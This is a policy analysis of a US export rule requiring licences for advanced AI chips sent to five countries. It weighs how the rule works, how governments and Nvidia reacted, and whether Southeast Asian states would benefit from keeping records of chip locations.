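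Companies now need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in Malaysia gets the same servers without one. BIS will also receive reports on the American company's chips that the Malaysian government won't automatically see. Malaysia could get the same information cheaply by requiring importers to report it.

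The restriction on rental applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A company needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or the others that the rule covers. Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

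12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 eight-chip servers, worth perhaps $38 million. A data centre with newer, faster chips would reach the threshold with fewer of them. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two buildings that share work over a network, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres".

A chip record would help here even though it wouldn't name customers. If the record listed 600 H200s at a site, with a combined TPP of 9.5 million, officials would know that the site couldn't exceed the threshold on its own, even if all its customers were Chinese. They could then concentrate on larger sites and on finding out which smaller sites were linked.

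The restriction also covers changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence to later rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

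Countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions and further licence requirements. BIS may also lower their status in the US export control system, and it may put companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could do the most damage, because they could affect factories that have never handled an AI chip.

### Could better records get a country off the list?

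The rule's summary explains how the US commerce secretary can add countries to the five listed, but not what a country could do to be removed. BIS listed the five because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable or higher than normal. Reducing that risk ought to help a country get removed, but a government can't tell from the summary how many missing chips would be acceptable, or whether a good record would help at all.

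The 2010 American law on diversion to Iran was clearer, since a country could delay or end the penalties by strengthening its export controls. Hosting states would have a better reason to keep records if the United States offered something similar for chips. For example, it could stop requiring licences for sales to low-risk buyers in Malaysia if, for a year, Malaysia confirmed the arrival of 98 percent of the chips whose serial numbers exporters reported, explained the rest and allowed random inspections. These numbers are illustrative, but both governments could check whether Malaysia had met them.

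The officials who run EXBS can't offer this. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. A ministry might spend two years following a State Department adviser's suggestions and then find that the people who could change the rule wanted something else. It should therefore ask for a written commitment from Commerce before agreeing to share its data.

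Hosting states can ask for clearer terms, because the rule is interim and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Even if BIS refuses to say how a country could leave the list, a record might help with individual applications, since a reviewer would probably find it easier to approve a company's next 100 servers after confirming where the last 100 went.

### Reactions to the rule

Malaysia at first said it would comply. On 18 November Johari told data centres to follow the American rules and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". But Malaysiakini reported that he was asking the United States to clarify how the licensing would work and what the rules meant for data centres that served third parties.

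By December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was setting limits on the US conditions Malaysia would accept. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He would not accept conditions that prevented companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila.

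His remarks don't quite fit the November rule, which covers chips that companies bring to Malaysia for data centres, not chips they make there. The two governments may be negotiating about both. He objected to excluding Chinese companies, and his remarks don't rule out a chip record that treats Chinese and American owners alike.

Singapore defended its reputation but did not reject the rule. Ang reported that its government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, and that it was working with affected companies to understand the impact. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country had prepared for the rule and did not want to become a transshipment hub for American goods bound for China. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule might affect operations and investment. Any public response from Brazil's government is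 hard to find.

The Southeast Asian governments may yet respond together. Anwar said on 6 December that he was discussing a common position with other ASEAN leaders and that Malaysia and Singapore had begun working out a joint response (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026). A common position could be just a joint complaint, but if the governments also agreed on a common format for chip records, Malaysia could check its records of chips leaving for Singapore against Singapore's records of arrivals, and smugglers would gain less by moving to a neighbouring country.

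Nvidia's reaction had a more immediate effect. The company told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro then told buyers that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. The report's sources didn't know whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

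A lot of investment is at risk. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres since 2021, and Anwar warned that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers in the wider chip industry. Analysts also expect harm to investment and operations in Indonesia, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). These are warnings about what might happen. By early December the rule was less than three weeks old, and its effects were hard to separate from those of the Megaspeed scandal, which had already made lenders nervous.

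### Would cooperation pay?

The main benefit of cooperation would be access to chips. Suppose an operator has borrowed $100 million at 8 percent to build a hall for 1,000 AI servers. The interest costs about $22,000 a day while the hall stands empty. If registering a server takes $100 of staff time, as estimated earlier, registering all 1,000 would cost $100,000. The operator would save money if the record shortened the wait for a licence by five days. This assumes that the United States would process applications faster for countries with good records, which it hasn't promised to do.

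A record could also improve a country's reputation with lenders and with companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. This benefit is smaller but more dependable, because a bank can use a credible record to check a borrower whether or not Washington changes its rule.

Chinese business is the largest potential loss, but the November rule already restricts much of it, whatever the Malaysian government does. Keeping a record would also drive away some customers who use chips lawfully but don't want officials to know much about their suppliers, and some who are breaking the rule and fear discovery. Malaysia might be able to reassure the lawful customers, since a chip record lists hardware and not what customers do with it. It would still have to worry about China's reaction, because China is its largest trading partner and may dislike having Chinese-owned servers listed in a file that American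 officials can read.

Governments also have reason to fear that the United States would use the record against them. If Washington punishes a country that counts its chips and finds 600 missing, but spares a neighbour that knows of no problem because it never counts, others will conclude that it is safer not to count. A data exchange agreement should therefore state that a host that reports missing chips within, say, 30 days and investigates will not be treated as tolerating evasion because of that loss. This protection would need an exception for governments that report the same kind of loss every year and never find anyone responsible.

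Sovereignty would be a more serious objection if American officials had direct access to the database. The Malaysian government could instead keep the data on its own servers and answer questions about particular serial numbers. This would also protect trade secrets, since American officials wouldn't see how many chips each company owned. But the Malaysian ministry could give false answers, so the United States would probably want inspections in return.

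Companies already want help, though mostly not with tracking chips. Malaysian industry leaders asked for clearer guidance and support with US licences, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Donors could start with that help, since assistance that began with a demand for serial numbers would look much more like policing. A small office in Kuala Lumpur could help companies fill in US licence applications, and its staff could also explain the import notice to them.

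### Whose policy would the record serve?

In earlier export control assistance, an EXBS trainer could tell a ministry that it was helping its own country meet an obligation under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every state. No UN resolution requires Malaysia to keep AI chips from Chinese companies. That is mainly an American policy, and a Malaysian minister could reasonably ask why Malaysian taxpayers should help pay to enforce it.

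American policy also changes often. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which was never enforced and which the November rule formally abolished. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips to China would be refused with case-by-case review. Ten months later the United States tightened the rules for Southeast Asia. A government that copied each of these decisions into its own law would have to keep amending it, and would have trouble explaining to its own companies why Washington might license a chip for China that they weren't allowed to send there.

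The objection is weaker if states are asked only to record where chips are, not to enforce a ban. A ministry can keep such a record without deciding who should have the chips, and the record stays useful when American rules change. The UN obligation also had less effect in practice than the objection implies, since five of ASEAN's eleven members still have no export control law. Governments often acted when they wanted something, as the UAE did when it wanted nuclear technology.

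A hosting state might want a chip record for its own reasons. An eight-chip server can use around 10 kilowatts, so if a company gives notice that it will install 1,000 servers, the ministry can warn the electricity supplier to expect about 10 megawatts of new demand. If the government offers tax breaks for AI investment, it can use the record to check that the equipment exists. The record could also help police identify stolen servers and show the government whom to approach if it wanted to reserve some computing power for local universities.

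For these reasons, a government would probably still record each site's owner, operator, number of chips and electricity use if the United States withdrew its rule. It would have much less reason to log the serial number of every replacement board or to tell American officials that a server had arrived, but outsiders need those details to check the record.

The costs could be divided fairly if Malaysia or Indonesia paid for the parts of the record that it wants for planning and tax, and the United States and other exporting states paid for serial-number tracking, inspections and data exchange. The hosting state would own the whole record and decide separately what to share. If it refused to share serial numbers, it would still have a useful planning tool, but the United States would have little reason to ease its export licensing.
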